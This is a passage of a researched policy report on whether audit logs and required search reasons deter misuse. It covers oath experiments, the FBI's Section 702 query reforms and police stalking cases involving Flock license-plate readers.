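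These failed replications compared where people sign, and both groups signed something, so they do not show whether a declaration is better than none. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested that in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online sorting task, reported their own earnings, and paid 35% of the reported amount in "tax", which went to the Red Cross. One group made no promise. The others each agreed to one of 21 honesty oaths, either a plain one for comparison or one of 20 that the researchers had selected from 98 suggestions.

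Without an oath, participants reported on average 82.3% of what they had earned. A plain oath, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", raised this to 85.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of oaths tested. The most effective oath replaced "in this study" with a description of the task, "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It raised the average to 89.7%, and the share of participants who underreported fell from 31.3% to 18.5%.

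| | Average share of income reported | Participants who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain oath | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Oath stating that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Oath naming the specific act | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Oaths that stated the rule or named the act generally did better than those that appealed to trust, empathy or the participant's good character. This suggests that a field should ask users to confirm something specific, for example that the person they are searching for is not a relative, neighbor or former partner. A general promise of proper use makes it easier for users to persuade themselves that their search is an exception. But the evidence for this is not firm. None of the 20 more elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain one once Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and none of the groups they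 asked for forecasts, including behavioral scientists, predicted which oath would do best.

Across all the oaths, participants who had to retype the text reported only slightly more of their income than those who ticked a box (86.7% against 85.8%). The gap was larger for the oath that named the specific act (92.4% against 86.9%). Participants who took the oath immediately before reporting their income reported 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task. A field that appears at the moment of the search should therefore work slightly better than an agreement that employees sign once a year, although Zickfeld and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of this size would be too small to matter.

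Judging from the reported tax losses, the average participant in this game owed about 24 pence, so the temptation to cheat was tiny. Participants were also anonymous and took the oath once, while a detective might fill in the same purpose field thirty times in a shift. Zickfeld and colleagues note that field studies of honesty pledges against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have produced mixed or null results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports another series of experiments, in which the average effect was small (about an eighth of a standard deviation). In one study, participants who took the oath were more dishonest than those who did not.

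Even with the most effective oath, nearly one in five participants cheated for a few pence. A declaration is unlikely to stop someone with as much to gain as the sergeant in the Van Buren case.

### Checking that people can see

In the hospital and the Indonesian villages, and presumably in the restaurants, the records existed regardless of the change the researchers studied. Misconduct fell when employees or officials had reason to believe that someone was examining those records. None of these studies introduced a log in some places but not others, so they cannot show how much misuse a log alone prevents, only that a great deal can remain when one exists.

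The reductions ranged from about 30% in the villages to 95% in the hospital, which makes sense if people respond to the chance that their misconduct will be recognized as well as the chance of being audited. The hospital email referred to something the recipient had just done, so the recipient knew the center could recognize it and would probably do so again. Village officials knew an auditor was coming, but could still hope the auditor would not be able to prove how much gravel was under the surface. An announcement that "all searches are logged and subject to audit" gives users even less to worry about, since they can't tell from it whether anyone has ever caught a false reason.

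It is less clear whether an organization could get the same effect by bluffing. Olken had auditors visit one village in each participating area early in construction so that officials would take the threat seriously, and all the promised audits took place. Almost none of the warned hospital employees repeated the offense, even though they saw no colleague punished for up to seven months, but the email had proved to them that the center was watching. Users who receive only general warnings, and never hear of a search that led to a question, would have much more reason to conclude that nobody reads the log.

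## The FBI's written reasons for searching Americans' communications, before and after

None of the experiments tested whether employees behave better when they must write down a reason. The closest real-world case is the FBI, which introduced a stated-purpose field for one kind of sensitive search in 2019 and has rebuilt it twice since. Throughout, lawyers elsewhere in the Justice Department counted searches that broke the rules.

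The searches cover data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a provision Congress passed in 2008. It lets the National Security Agency order companies such as Google and AT&T, without a warrant, to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in The New York Times that the program targeted 349,823 foreigners in 2025. It also collects the messages Americans exchange with them. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, and its employees may search that part for an American's name, phone number or email address only if they are looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits mostly in secret, reviews these rules every year.

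### From a menu to free text

The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered, traces the field's history. Before 2019, FBI employees did not have to record why they were searching for an American, although employees of the other three agencies with access did. From about 2016, the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), which checks the searches, found more and more that broke the rules, often because employees misunderstood the legal standard. In October 2018, the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution. It also favored a proposal to have employees write down a reason before seeing the results, which it thought would help reviewers and make employees consider the standard.

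In the version of the system the FBI introduced in 2019, users labeled each search term as American, presumed American or neither. If they chose either of the first two, the system ran the search but hid the messages until they gave a reason. They could type one or pick a common situation from a menu, such as the person being in contact with a lawful target.

Serious violations continued. Employees ran improper searches for people arrested during the protests and unrest of summer 2020, for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for members of Congress. In September 2021, the court said it was "questionable how effectively" the menu produced the written statement of facts that the rules required. An employee who picks "in contact with a target" doesn't have to say which target or how the employee knows, and may not have considered either. That fall, the FBI began requiring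 employees to state the specific facts in free text.

The search still ran before the user entered a reason. NSD found several cases in which employees had run a search and then used workarounds to read the messages without entering one. In September 2023, the FBI therefore changed the system so that a search would not run until the user had entered a reason. Congress made this a legal requirement in April 2024.

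Moving the field ahead of the search probably had another benefit. The legal standard applies to running a search as well as to reading the results. In 2022, an employee who started typing a reason and realized that no facts supported it had already broken the rules by running the search, so the field could only improve that employee's next search. Now the employee can cancel before the search runs.

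### How far violations fell

NSD judged that about 9.4% of the searches it reviewed in 2021 failed the legal standard. The share fell to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the year beginning April 20, 2024. The FBI's own audit office found a similar improvement in two samples, which also included searches of data from other FISA surveillance. The share of searches that met the standard rose from 82% in the first sample, which ended in March 2021, to 96% in the second, which began that July.

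Until 2024, the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) reviewed only a fraction of the FBI's searches. It then began to review every search that FBI employees labeled as involving an American, about 9,089 in the first year. It found that 127 broke the rules, including 68 that didn't meet the legal standard for a search.

| Result of NSD's review, April 2024 to April 2025 | Searches |
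|---|---|
| Complied with the rules | 8,962 |
| Failed the standard: misspelled search term | 37 |
| Failed the standard: broader than the approved search | 13 |
| Failed the standard: too few facts to justify it | 18 |
| Met the standard, but lacked an approval or an adequate written reason | 59 |

A search for a misspelled name fails the standard because the employee has no facts about anyone with that name. Writing a reason does little to prevent typing errors and is much more relevant to the 18 searches made without enough facts, which were only 0.2% of the total. DOJ OIG gives no such breakdown for 2021, so how much that kind of violation fell is unknown.

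The figures may understate the improvement. When employees chose a reason from the menu, a reviewer who saw only "in contact with a target" might have assumed that facts supported it. Once employees had to write down the facts, the reviewer could see when those facts were too weak. NSD therefore probably recognized a larger share of the violations after 2021, even though it counted fewer. The increase may be modest, because reviewers could always ask an employee for more information.

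### Reforms that arrived together

DOJ OIG concludes that writing down a reason probably helped by making employees think about the standard before searching, but it does not estimate how much. The FBI adopted many reforms within a few years, and several of them could explain the same decline.

| Period | Main reforms | Reviewed searches failing the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Section 702 data left out unless the user opts in; lawyer approves batches of 100 or more searches; free-text reason | 9.4% |
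| 2022 | New annual training; senior approval for politically sensitive searches | 3.1% |
| 2023 | Graded penalties; reason required before the search runs; lawyer approves all batches | No figure given |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Lawyer approves each search for an American; NSD reviews every one | Under 1% |

The switch to an opt-in default is the strongest rival explanation for the early improvement. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, and many employees did not realize they were searching it. The official count of searches for Americans then fell from 2,964,643 in the year ending November 2021 to 119,383 the following year. Batches of searches from one hacking investigation had inflated the first figure, but the second was also 86% below the count for 2020. In April 2022, the court called the new default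 the "only apparent explanation" for an early part of this decline.

Changing a default could lower the failure rate without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose, for example, that 94 of 1,000 searches fail the standard, and 65 of those 94 come from employees who do not know they are searching the data. Removing those 65 leaves 29 failures in 935 searches, which lowers the failure rate from 9.4% to 3.1%. The actual change also removed many proper searches, so its effect is harder to calculate, but it could have accounted for much of the improvement.

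Batches had a similarly large effect on the totals, because one wrong decision could produce thousands of improper searches. NSD found tens of thousands of violations from batches between 2019 and 2021. Every batch has needed a lawyer's approval since September 2023, and NSD has found only two batch searches since then that failed the standard. The number of batches also fell, from 51 in the spring of 2022 to 5 in the spring of 2025.

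The graded penalties, individual approvals and review of every search all came after the failure rate had fallen to 3.1%, so they can't explain that early decline. They could explain the later drop to below 1%, but that drop also came after the field moved to the start of the search.

Searches labeled as for foreigners offer a rough comparison, since they require neither a written reason nor, in most cases, a lawyer's approval. NSD reviewed 10,667 of them from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found that 149 broke the rules. Of these, 64 were searches for Americans that had been mislabeled. The other 85 were 0.8% of the searches reviewed, about the same as the 0.7% of searches for Americans that failed the standard. FBI employees can evidently reach a low failure rate without a mandatory written reason, at least after years of training and with the new default in place.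 But the standard is probably easier to meet for a foreigner, and reviewers may miss more violations when there is no written reason to read.

Introducing the free-text field in some offices before others would have been a better test. One field office went further than the rest from June 2023, requiring a written reason and a lawyer's approval for searches for foreigners as well as Americans. DOJ OIG reports that the office's employees liked having their reasons on record, but gives no failure rate for the office.

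### Mild penalties and close review

The FBI's penalties for negligent searches increase with each violation in a two-year period. After the first, the employee loses access until they have retrained. After the second, a lawyer must approve all their searches for between two weeks and a year. After the third, the FBI decides whether the employee should have access at all. The FBI refers suspected intentional or reckless misconduct to its internal investigators.

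Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under this scheme. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. All six negligent employees lost access and had to retrain, and none had a second negligent violation.

The FBI's handling of honest mistakes in logged searches for Americans is nearly the reverse of the cheap policy in Becker's model, which would catch few people and punish them severely. Since April 2024, NSD has reviewed every such search, and most mistakes bring no penalty beyond having to explain them. The low failure rate fits the criminological finding that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, but the FBI case doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the penalties and how much to the approvals.

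### Searches that never reached the log

The review of "every" search covered only what the system recognized as a search. The FBI's main system had a filter that listed people who had communicated with a foreign target. An employee could pick a name from the list and read that person's messages. If the person was an American, this was a search for an American, but the FBI had not treated it as one. The system therefore required no reason or approval and did not record that the employee had used the filter.

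NSD learned of the filter around August 2024, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. NSD thought most of the filtered searches had probably met the standard, because each was narrower than the search that had produced the list, but it could not check without a record. The FBI later changed the filter to log each use and show the normal prompts, then switched it back on.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an essay by supporters of a warrant requirement, argues that the number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that also supports one, adds that the reported increase in compliance "cannot be taken at face value". Even 1,000 uncounted searches for Americans using the filter would raise the overall failure rate from 0.7% to 1.7% if 10% of them failed the standard.

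The trend may still be real despite this gap, since employees may also have used the filter in 2021. But if they used it more often as ordinary searches came to take more work, the recorded improvement would overstate the real one, and nobody can tell from the log whether they did.

NSD's lawyers have no direct access to the system, but they sometimes watch employees use it during visits and have periodically identified functions that lead to violations. Watching the system in use can reveal gaps that reading logs would not, but it may have to be repeated for every new feature. Savage and Barnes reported that in March 2026 the court objected to similar filters at several agencies, including another one at the FBI, and ordered the agencies to redesign them. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York Times, reported that the Justice Department was appealing.

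The FBI has also changed how it counts searches. Just Security notes that it first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, but later adopted a method that comes closer to counting the Americans searched for than the searches themselves. The lower figures for 2021 and 2022 in DOJ OIG's series presumably reflect this method. That series still shows a very steep decline, which the new method does not explain, but comparing 3.4 million with the latest counts exaggerates the decline. For example, the official count for the year to November 2024 was 5,518, but NSD reviewed about 9,089 searches in a largely overlapping twelve-month period.

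### What happened to the law in 2026

*The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) described how Congress repeatedly postponed Section 702's expiry for short periods while it looked for a compromise. The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, according to *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group. Collection continues because the court had already approved the program for another year. That approval lasts until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, supporters were trying to renew the law before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms.

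The FBI's duty to collect written reasons presumably continues, because the search procedures that the court approves also require it. But the Justice Department's legal duty to audit every search for an American ended no later than April 20, 2026. DOJ OIG had recommended that NSD keep reviewing all of them anyway, and the FBI replied that it would continue to work with NSD on this.

Newer figures give the number of searches but not the share that broke the rules. The FBI told Congress that searches rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in the year to November 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026). The Record noted that the FBI's letter did not explain the increase. The court's annual ruling usually describes recent violations, but the government missed the legal deadline for declassifying the March 2026 ruling (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores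 Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). EPIC has sued for its release. Until the government publishes newer compliance figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the failure rate has stayed below 1%.

### Audit fatigue

The official count of searches for Americans fell by 90% from the year ending November 2023 to the year ending November 2024. Several officials worried that employees had become too cautious, and some told DOJ OIG that the FBI might be missing signs of serious threats. They suggested that paperwork, fear of discipline and "audit fatigue" (weariness with the questions that follow a search) were discouraging employees from searching. Both NSD and the FBI's audit office were reviewing every search for an American and could contact the employee about it weeks later. Since many searches find nothing, some employees might decide that searching isn't worth the trouble.

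The evidence that employees held back from running searches is mostly second-hand. None of the employees who run searches said they had done so themselves, although several had heard that colleagues had. Some said that answering auditors' questions was not a significant burden. But an employee might be reluctant to tell an inspector general about skipping a search that could have revealed a threat. Nobody at the FBI, NSD or DOJ OIG has analyzed why the number of searches fell.

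A search that an employee decides not to run leaves no entry in the log, and excessive caution can improve the compliance rate. Suppose FBI employees would normally run 1,000 searches, of which 10 are improper. If they become nervous and skip the 200 they feel least sure about, including 5 of the improper ones, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%, but the FBI also loses 195 proper searches. An organization that judges a stated-purpose field only by its compliance rate will not notice that loss.

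Just Security uses audit fatigue as an argument for warrants. If a judge had to approve each search, an employee with a weak case would face only a refusal, and would have less reason to be overcautious. Warrants might reduce the fear of discipline, but applying to a court would probably take more work than filling in the FBI's present form. DOJ OIG recommended a smaller change, that the FBI's audit office complement NSD's reviews instead of duplicating them.

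### Honest mistakes and deliberate misuse

Most of the violations that NSD explained came from employees who misunderstood the standard, did not know which data they were searching, or mistyped a name. Requiring a written reason works well for the first problem. An employee who misunderstands the standard but is trying to follow it has no motive to hide the real reason for a search, so a lawyer can read that reason, see that it does not meet the standard, and explain why.

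An insider who knows that a search is improper will write a false reason for it. The FBI's checks are stronger than those on most plate-reader searches, because a lawyer must approve the request and auditors can ask for supporting records, so inventing a connection to a foreign target would be risky. But if an agent's former partner really has exchanged emails with a target, the records will support the agent's stated reason.

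The failure rate below 1% thus counts only the searches that reviewers recognized as failing the standard. Adding 20 searches whose misuse was well disguised to the 68 known failures would raise the rate only from 0.75% to 0.97%. But the misuse would matter a great deal to the 20 people whose messages an agent had read for personal reasons, as intelligence staff elsewhere have done to their partners.

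The few known cases of possible deliberate evasion involved the labels on searches rather than the written reasons. Before the reason field moved to the start of the search, one of the six negligent employees had labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The employee whom the FBI referred to its investigators had wrongly marked searches for members of media organizations as not sensitive, and the investigators were to determine whether this was a deliberate way of avoiding approval. The labels are unverified claims by the user, and they determine which controls apply. NSD reads all the searches labeled American but only samples of the others, so a dishonest employee has good reason to choose the wrong label. In the samples, about 0.6% of the searches labeled as foreign were really for Americans. Most of these were apparently mislabeled by mistake, since one employee who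 had followed outdated guidance accounted for more than half.

Software can check some of these labels. The FBI's audit office has developed a training tool that recognizes likely American search terms, such as American phone numbers and addresses, and prompts the user to confirm a label that doesn't fit. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help employees write reasons that comply with the rules. That might reduce honest mistakes and paperwork, but it could also give a dishonest employee a convincing reason. If the software wrote most of the reason, a good one would no longer be much evidence that the employee had thought about the standard.

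## Police officers caught searching for personal reasons

The FBI's figures mostly cover honest mistakes, but dozens of known cases involving plate readers appear to be deliberate misuse. In these cases, police officers who had no proper reason to search for a car entered a reason anyway, and the log recorded each search. The cases show what the officers typed, how long they continued and who eventually noticed. Many are still in court, so those charges are unproved.

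### Milwaukee: "investigation"

Between March 26 and May 26, 2025, a Milwaukee officer searched Flock 124 times for the car of someone he was dating and 55 times for the car of that person's former partner, according to the criminal complaint cited in *Milwaukee officer charged in flock camera misuse* (Luthern and Clarey, 2026). The officer gave "investigation" as his reason, although nobody was investigating either driver.

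The department had the usual controls of individual logins and a required reason for each search, and a 2023 memo warned officers that they could face discipline for private use. According to prosecutors, the former partner, not the department, discovered the searches by entering a license plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released by police. The officer's name appeared repeatedly, and the driver complained. The investigation began in December 2025, more than six months after the last of the 179 searches.

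Detectives then pulled the officer's searches for those two months and found the 124 searches for the other car. The log had not alerted anyone in the department, but after the complaint detectives used it to identify a second victim and count the searches exactly. The case closely resembles the earlier example of an officer with 180 improper searches, whom a 1% random audit would probably miss if reviewers could not check the stated reasons.

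The officer pleaded guilty to attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanor, and received a year's probation and a $500 fine (FOX6, *Flock search misuse*, 2026). In July 2026, prosecutors also charged an internal-affairs detective who had helped investigate him. They allege that the detective used Flock to monitor somebody too (Holmes, *Menasha officer sentenced for abusing Flock as statewide reckoning continues*, 2026).

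### Menasha: "welfare"

In October 2025, an off-duty officer from Menasha, also in Wisconsin, used Flock at home to look for his ex-girlfriend's vehicles. The Badger Project's *Menasha PD hired a wandering officer* (2026) reports five searches in eight days, while Holmes counts seven. The widest search covered more than 92,000 cameras. The officer's stated reason was "welfare", according to TMJ4's *Former Menasha officer jailed after Flock misuse conviction*. Police often check on people's welfare, so a reviewer would have had little cause to question it.

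The officer allegedly texted the woman that he had verified she had not gone to a certain clinic, according to an affidavit described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation from August 2026. She suspected that he was tracking her and went to the police in nearby Appleton, where an investigator matched the searches to her vehicles. The officer admitted to the searches and said he had known they were wrong. He pleaded no contest, and a judge sentenced him to six months in jail and three years' probation.

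At the rates assumed earlier, a 1% random audit would have had about a 0.5% chance of catching five such searches. Software that looks for hundreds of repeated searches might also miss them unless it checked whether the officer was on duty.

### Braselton: the police chief

The third case involves the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia. According to logs on the website Have I Been Flocked, he searched about 600 times for the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter. The searches for the woman's car covered about 13 months, and many took place between midnight and 4 a.m. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, Van Pelt counted 2,707 searches by the chief in all, for only 42 plates and with four stated reasons, one of which was "005". Van Pelt created the website and opposes this kind of surveillance, and redactions in the logs may distort the totals, but anyone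 who sorted the chief's searches by plate would have seen an unusual pattern.

The woman knew about the searches long before any investigator did. In July 2024 the chief told her in a text message that he had used a Flock camera, and promised not to look again. In August 2025 she asked a court for a restraining order and wrote that he was tracking her with the cameras. The judge called his conduct "concerning" but denied the request because there was not enough evidence that he was currently stalking her. The log contained that evidence, but she could not access it at the time and did not feel safe asking the department he ran.

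She went to the sheriff's office at the judge's suggestion, and the office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. A Flock executive told WSB-TV that the bureau had contacted the company with a tip, and that Flock then handed over the log. The bureau arrested the chief in November 2025 on charges that included stalking and misuse of plate readers (*GBI Arrests Braselton Police Chief for Harassment and Stalking*, 2025). He died in April 2026, before the charges went to trial.

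### Why the false reasons did not stand out

A reviewer could learn almost nothing from "investigation", "welfare" or "005", but the reasons that honest officers gave were just as uninformative. Holmes notes that "investigation" was the most common entry in a 2025 analysis of Flock searches in Wisconsin. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute, a law firm that is suing Norfolk over its cameras, also found that one officer there had repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% had a link to a criminal case.

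A bare "investigation" would stand out only in a department whose officers normally gave an address or a case number.

Sometimes the stated reason for an improper search is honest. In Akron, Ohio, a police analyst and an officer tracked an activist who had criticized the police, and entered "activist recording" as the reason. This broke department policy, according to the Institute for Justice. Any reviewer who read that entry and knew the policy could have questioned it.

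The user named in the log may also not be the person who wanted the information. Prosecutors in Indianapolis have charged an officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches for a coworker who did not have access.

Once detectives were involved, a false reason could count against the officer who entered it. The Milwaukee complaint contrasts the officer's stated reason, "investigation", with the absence of any investigation.

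### How long the searches went on

The length of the known cases varies enormously. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) includes these examples, some of them still allegations:

| Place | Searches | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | 10 days |
| Orange City, Florida | More than 100 | 7 months |
| Katy, Texas | More than 2,000 | 11 months |
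| Haines City, Florida | More than 700 | 22 months |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Several years |

Some of the misuse may have lasted longer than these periods, because investigators can count only the searches they examine. In the Milwaukee case, for example, the two months are the period that detectives audited.

An officer who runs hundreds of searches under his own name presumably does not expect anyone to check. One such officer, formerly of Niceville, Florida, who pleaded no contest to stalking and misuse of a computer system, suggested as much to the Post. He said that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly and that the department did not audit it nearly enough. His account fits the deterrence model, though he had an obvious interest in making his conduct look normal, and his former chief replied that an audit had found only one offender.

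Users would also find it hard to predict the penalty. The Menasha officer went to jail for a handful of searches, while the Milwaukee officer received probation for 179. A Texas lieutenant who searched for several people dozens of times was suspended for two days. An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general decided he could not prove a crime. The current sheriff said his predecessor kept searching several times a day even after a prosecutor filed a complaint about him.

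### Who noticed

The Institute for Justice found dozens of cases of officers running searches for romantic reasons, only a few of which began with an internal investigation. Most came to light after victims went to the police, usually with a wider complaint of stalking.

Victims often found out because the officers told them, either directly or by revealing that they knew where the victims had been. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Post that an abuser wants to seem "omniscient and omnipotent". An officer who wants this has to reveal some of what he knows, which also exposes him. Victims get no such sign when someone quietly checks on a neighbor or sells an address to a criminal.

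Even victims who know about the searches may struggle to get an investigation started. In both Menasha and Braselton, the case moved forward only after the woman went to an agency other than the officer's own. A woman in Pennsylvania said police and prosecutors had dismissed her repeated warnings about her husband, an officer. He had sent her a screenshot of her license plate from a competing system, and he later pleaded guilty to stalking.

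Journalists and people using public log sites found other cases. Reporters noticed unusual patterns in published logs from two Florida sheriff's offices. A Post reporter's discovery in similar data led to charges against an officer in Georgetown, Indiana. A Massachusetts woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer learned from the log site Have I Been Flocked that he had been searching for her. These results are better than the Indonesian experience with public meetings would suggest, perhaps because a website lets a victim search for one plate in seconds and lets a reporter sort a whole log by officer.

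The institute's finding about internal investigations may be going out of date. According to its list, internal or unspecified audits uncovered at least six romantic cases and reporters uncovered at least five. Its wider database also contains a cluster of further audit findings from the summer of 2026. However, police also call a log search an "audit" when it follows a complaint, as in Milwaukee, so a victim's complaint may have prompted some of these audits.

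Attentive supervisors also sometimes catch misuse. In Kenosha County, Wisconsin, a lieutenant noticed that a deputy had run unusual searches for another deputy he was dating, labeling them "suspicious" while off duty. The deputy first tried to mislead the lieutenant, then admitted to the searches. The woman had known about them and thought they broke the rules, but had not reported them.

### Counting the cases

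The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with unauthorized license-plate-reader searches. It reviewed thousands of pages of court documents and police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims. In 26 of the cases, police or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's plate-reader system. Within about a week of publication, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen additional cases.

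A September 2026 version of the Institute for Justice's database, compiled from media reports and public records, contained 197 incidents. These include wrongful stops caused by misread plates and cases in which a whole agency shared data illegally, so the total doesn't show how many officers were dishonest. The institute campaigns for a warrant requirement, which gives it a reason to look hard for cases, but many of them rest on arrests, firings or court records that others can check.

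Neither collection would include many officers whose departments disciplined them quietly. In 2016 the Associated Press looked for such cases by requesting disciplinary records from all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. The requests covered police databases in general, which hold driving records, home addresses and criminal histories. For 2013 through 2015, the AP counted more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations and more than 250 reprimands or other lesser penalties. The records were incomplete, so the true number of disciplined employees was certainly higher. Personal searches were therefore a known problem before Flock installed its first camera in 2017.

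Intelligence agencies have had the same problem. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of its surveillance systems since the start of 2003. One employee collected the calls of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003, and came under investigation only because a woman he was sleeping with suspected he was listening to her. By contrast, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and a review of the audit records caught him four days later. He said he wanted to practice using the system.

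### Why known cases are a skewed sample

All these collections contain only misuse that somebody detected, which biases what they seem to show about the typical misuser. Suppose 1,000 officers misuse a system. A hundred stalk a partner and reveal what they know, while the other 900 look somebody up out of curiosity or as a favor and say nothing about it.

| Type of misuse | Officers | Chance of discovery | Known cases |
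|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking a partner | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Curiosity or favors | 900 | 1% | 9 |

In this invented example, stalkers are only 10% of the misusers but 77% of the known cases. A collection of real cases could be just as skewed. Victims discovered a large share of those cases, which could be partly because other misuse is rarely discovered at all. The cases also overrepresent people who searched hundreds of times, because each search is another chance to get caught.

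The bias can also make the controls look worse than they are. A supervisor who catches an officer after two searches may settle the matter with a reprimand that no reporter hears about. Collections of cases also leave out officers who considered looking up an ex but decided against it because of the log. The cases prove that logs and stated-purpose fields failed to deter some officers, but not how many others they deterred. Estimating how common misuse is requires reviewing all of a department's searches, whether or not anyone has complained.

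An investor in Flock told the Post that the number of cases was "infinitesimally small". The company has about 140,000 active users, so 46 cases would be roughly one user in 3,000. But if those 46 were 5% of the real total, 920 users would have misused the system, or one in 152. It is impossible to tell from the known cases alone which rate is closer to the truth.

### Flock's controls since July 2025

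Flock changed its controls several times as these cases accumulated. In July 2025 it let agencies require a case number for every search by their own officers, but this setting was off by default. In December 2025 it added the offense menu, which applied to everyone. With a menu, the Milwaukee officer might have selected a crime instead of entering "investigation", and that reason would have been just as false and perhaps more convincing.

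That December, Flock also removed information from its network audit logs, which show agencies how others have searched their cameras. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes an officer's reply to a records request, which said the change happened on December 11 and removed officer names and license plates, among other details. Flock later told customers that it would remove typed reasons from these logs too.

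The company had a serious reason for this. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that Have I Been Flocked had collected more than 2.3 million plates from unredacted logs released by police departments. Some of those plates belonged to people under active investigation, who could have used the site to learn that they were being investigated. But the Milwaukee driver discovered the officer's searches by looking up a plate on the same site. Agencies that share their cameras also can no longer see from these logs that an outside officer keeps searching for the same car. Departments can still publish the names of their own users, as the Cal Poly police do, but a victim may not know which department to ask.

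Publication also affected the stated reasons. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague as Permissible About Why They Use Flock* reports that police were advised to reveal as little as they could in the reason field. This protects investigations, but it also makes dishonest officers less conspicuous when they enter a single vague word.

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, its pattern detection software. It looks for repeated searches for one plate and for searches by off-duty officers. Techlicious reports that it can also flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. That would make it riskier for officers to enter case numbers from unrelated cases. The software was optional, and about a quarter of agencies had switched it on by the time of the Post's investigation.

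On August 13, 2026, about a week after that investigation appeared, Flock announced that all police customers would have to use case numbers and Audit Assistance by the end of the year. It also promised automatic lockouts, which suspend a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* quotes a company statement that the aim was to step in early "rather than simply documenting misuse after the fact".

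A lockout could have stopped the Milwaukee officer long before his 179th search. But a false alarm would do more harm with a lockout than with an email to a supervisor, because a detective following a real suspect may lose access at a bad moment. In Braselton, a lockout might not have helped much, since a chief who administers his department's account could approve his own searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, hopes mayors and city managers will take on more oversight in such towns, but the new requirements do not include this.

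Someone like the Menasha officer could claim an urgent worry about a person's welfare and use the emergency exception to avoid entering a case number. Catching the misuse would then depend on how carefully the administrator reviewed the flagged search.

The deadline is still a few weeks away. In November, the company's website still carried Langley's promise of the changes by the end of the year. The only adoption figure in that announcement was from August, when more than a third of customers were using Audit Assistance. The agencies that volunteered to use it may be the most willing to act on what it finds. Charges continue to appear, including one against a former officer in Norcross, Georgia, reported in CBS News' *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system* (2026).

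### What more arrests would show

Langley sees the arrests as a success. "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post. In the three cases above, however, victims raised the suspicion and the log then supplied evidence. His description fits some later cases much better. Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* credits the software with exposing five officers there. Rankin and Lauer reported that police in Savannah credited it after firing six employees. The sheriff of Bibb County credited it with uncovering misuse by deputies, three of whom now face charges. These Georgia cases are good evidence that pattern detection can find misuse that had gone unnoticed in the log.

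The arrests do not show how much misuse Flock's tools miss. The ACLU replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tools catch 95% of them or 5%, and it called for an independent evaluation. Arrests could also rise because of more misuse, more cameras or more attention from reporters and police chiefs, all of which may have played a part in the summer of 2026. Flock's detector was a few months old when the Post's investigation prompted many people to look at the logs.

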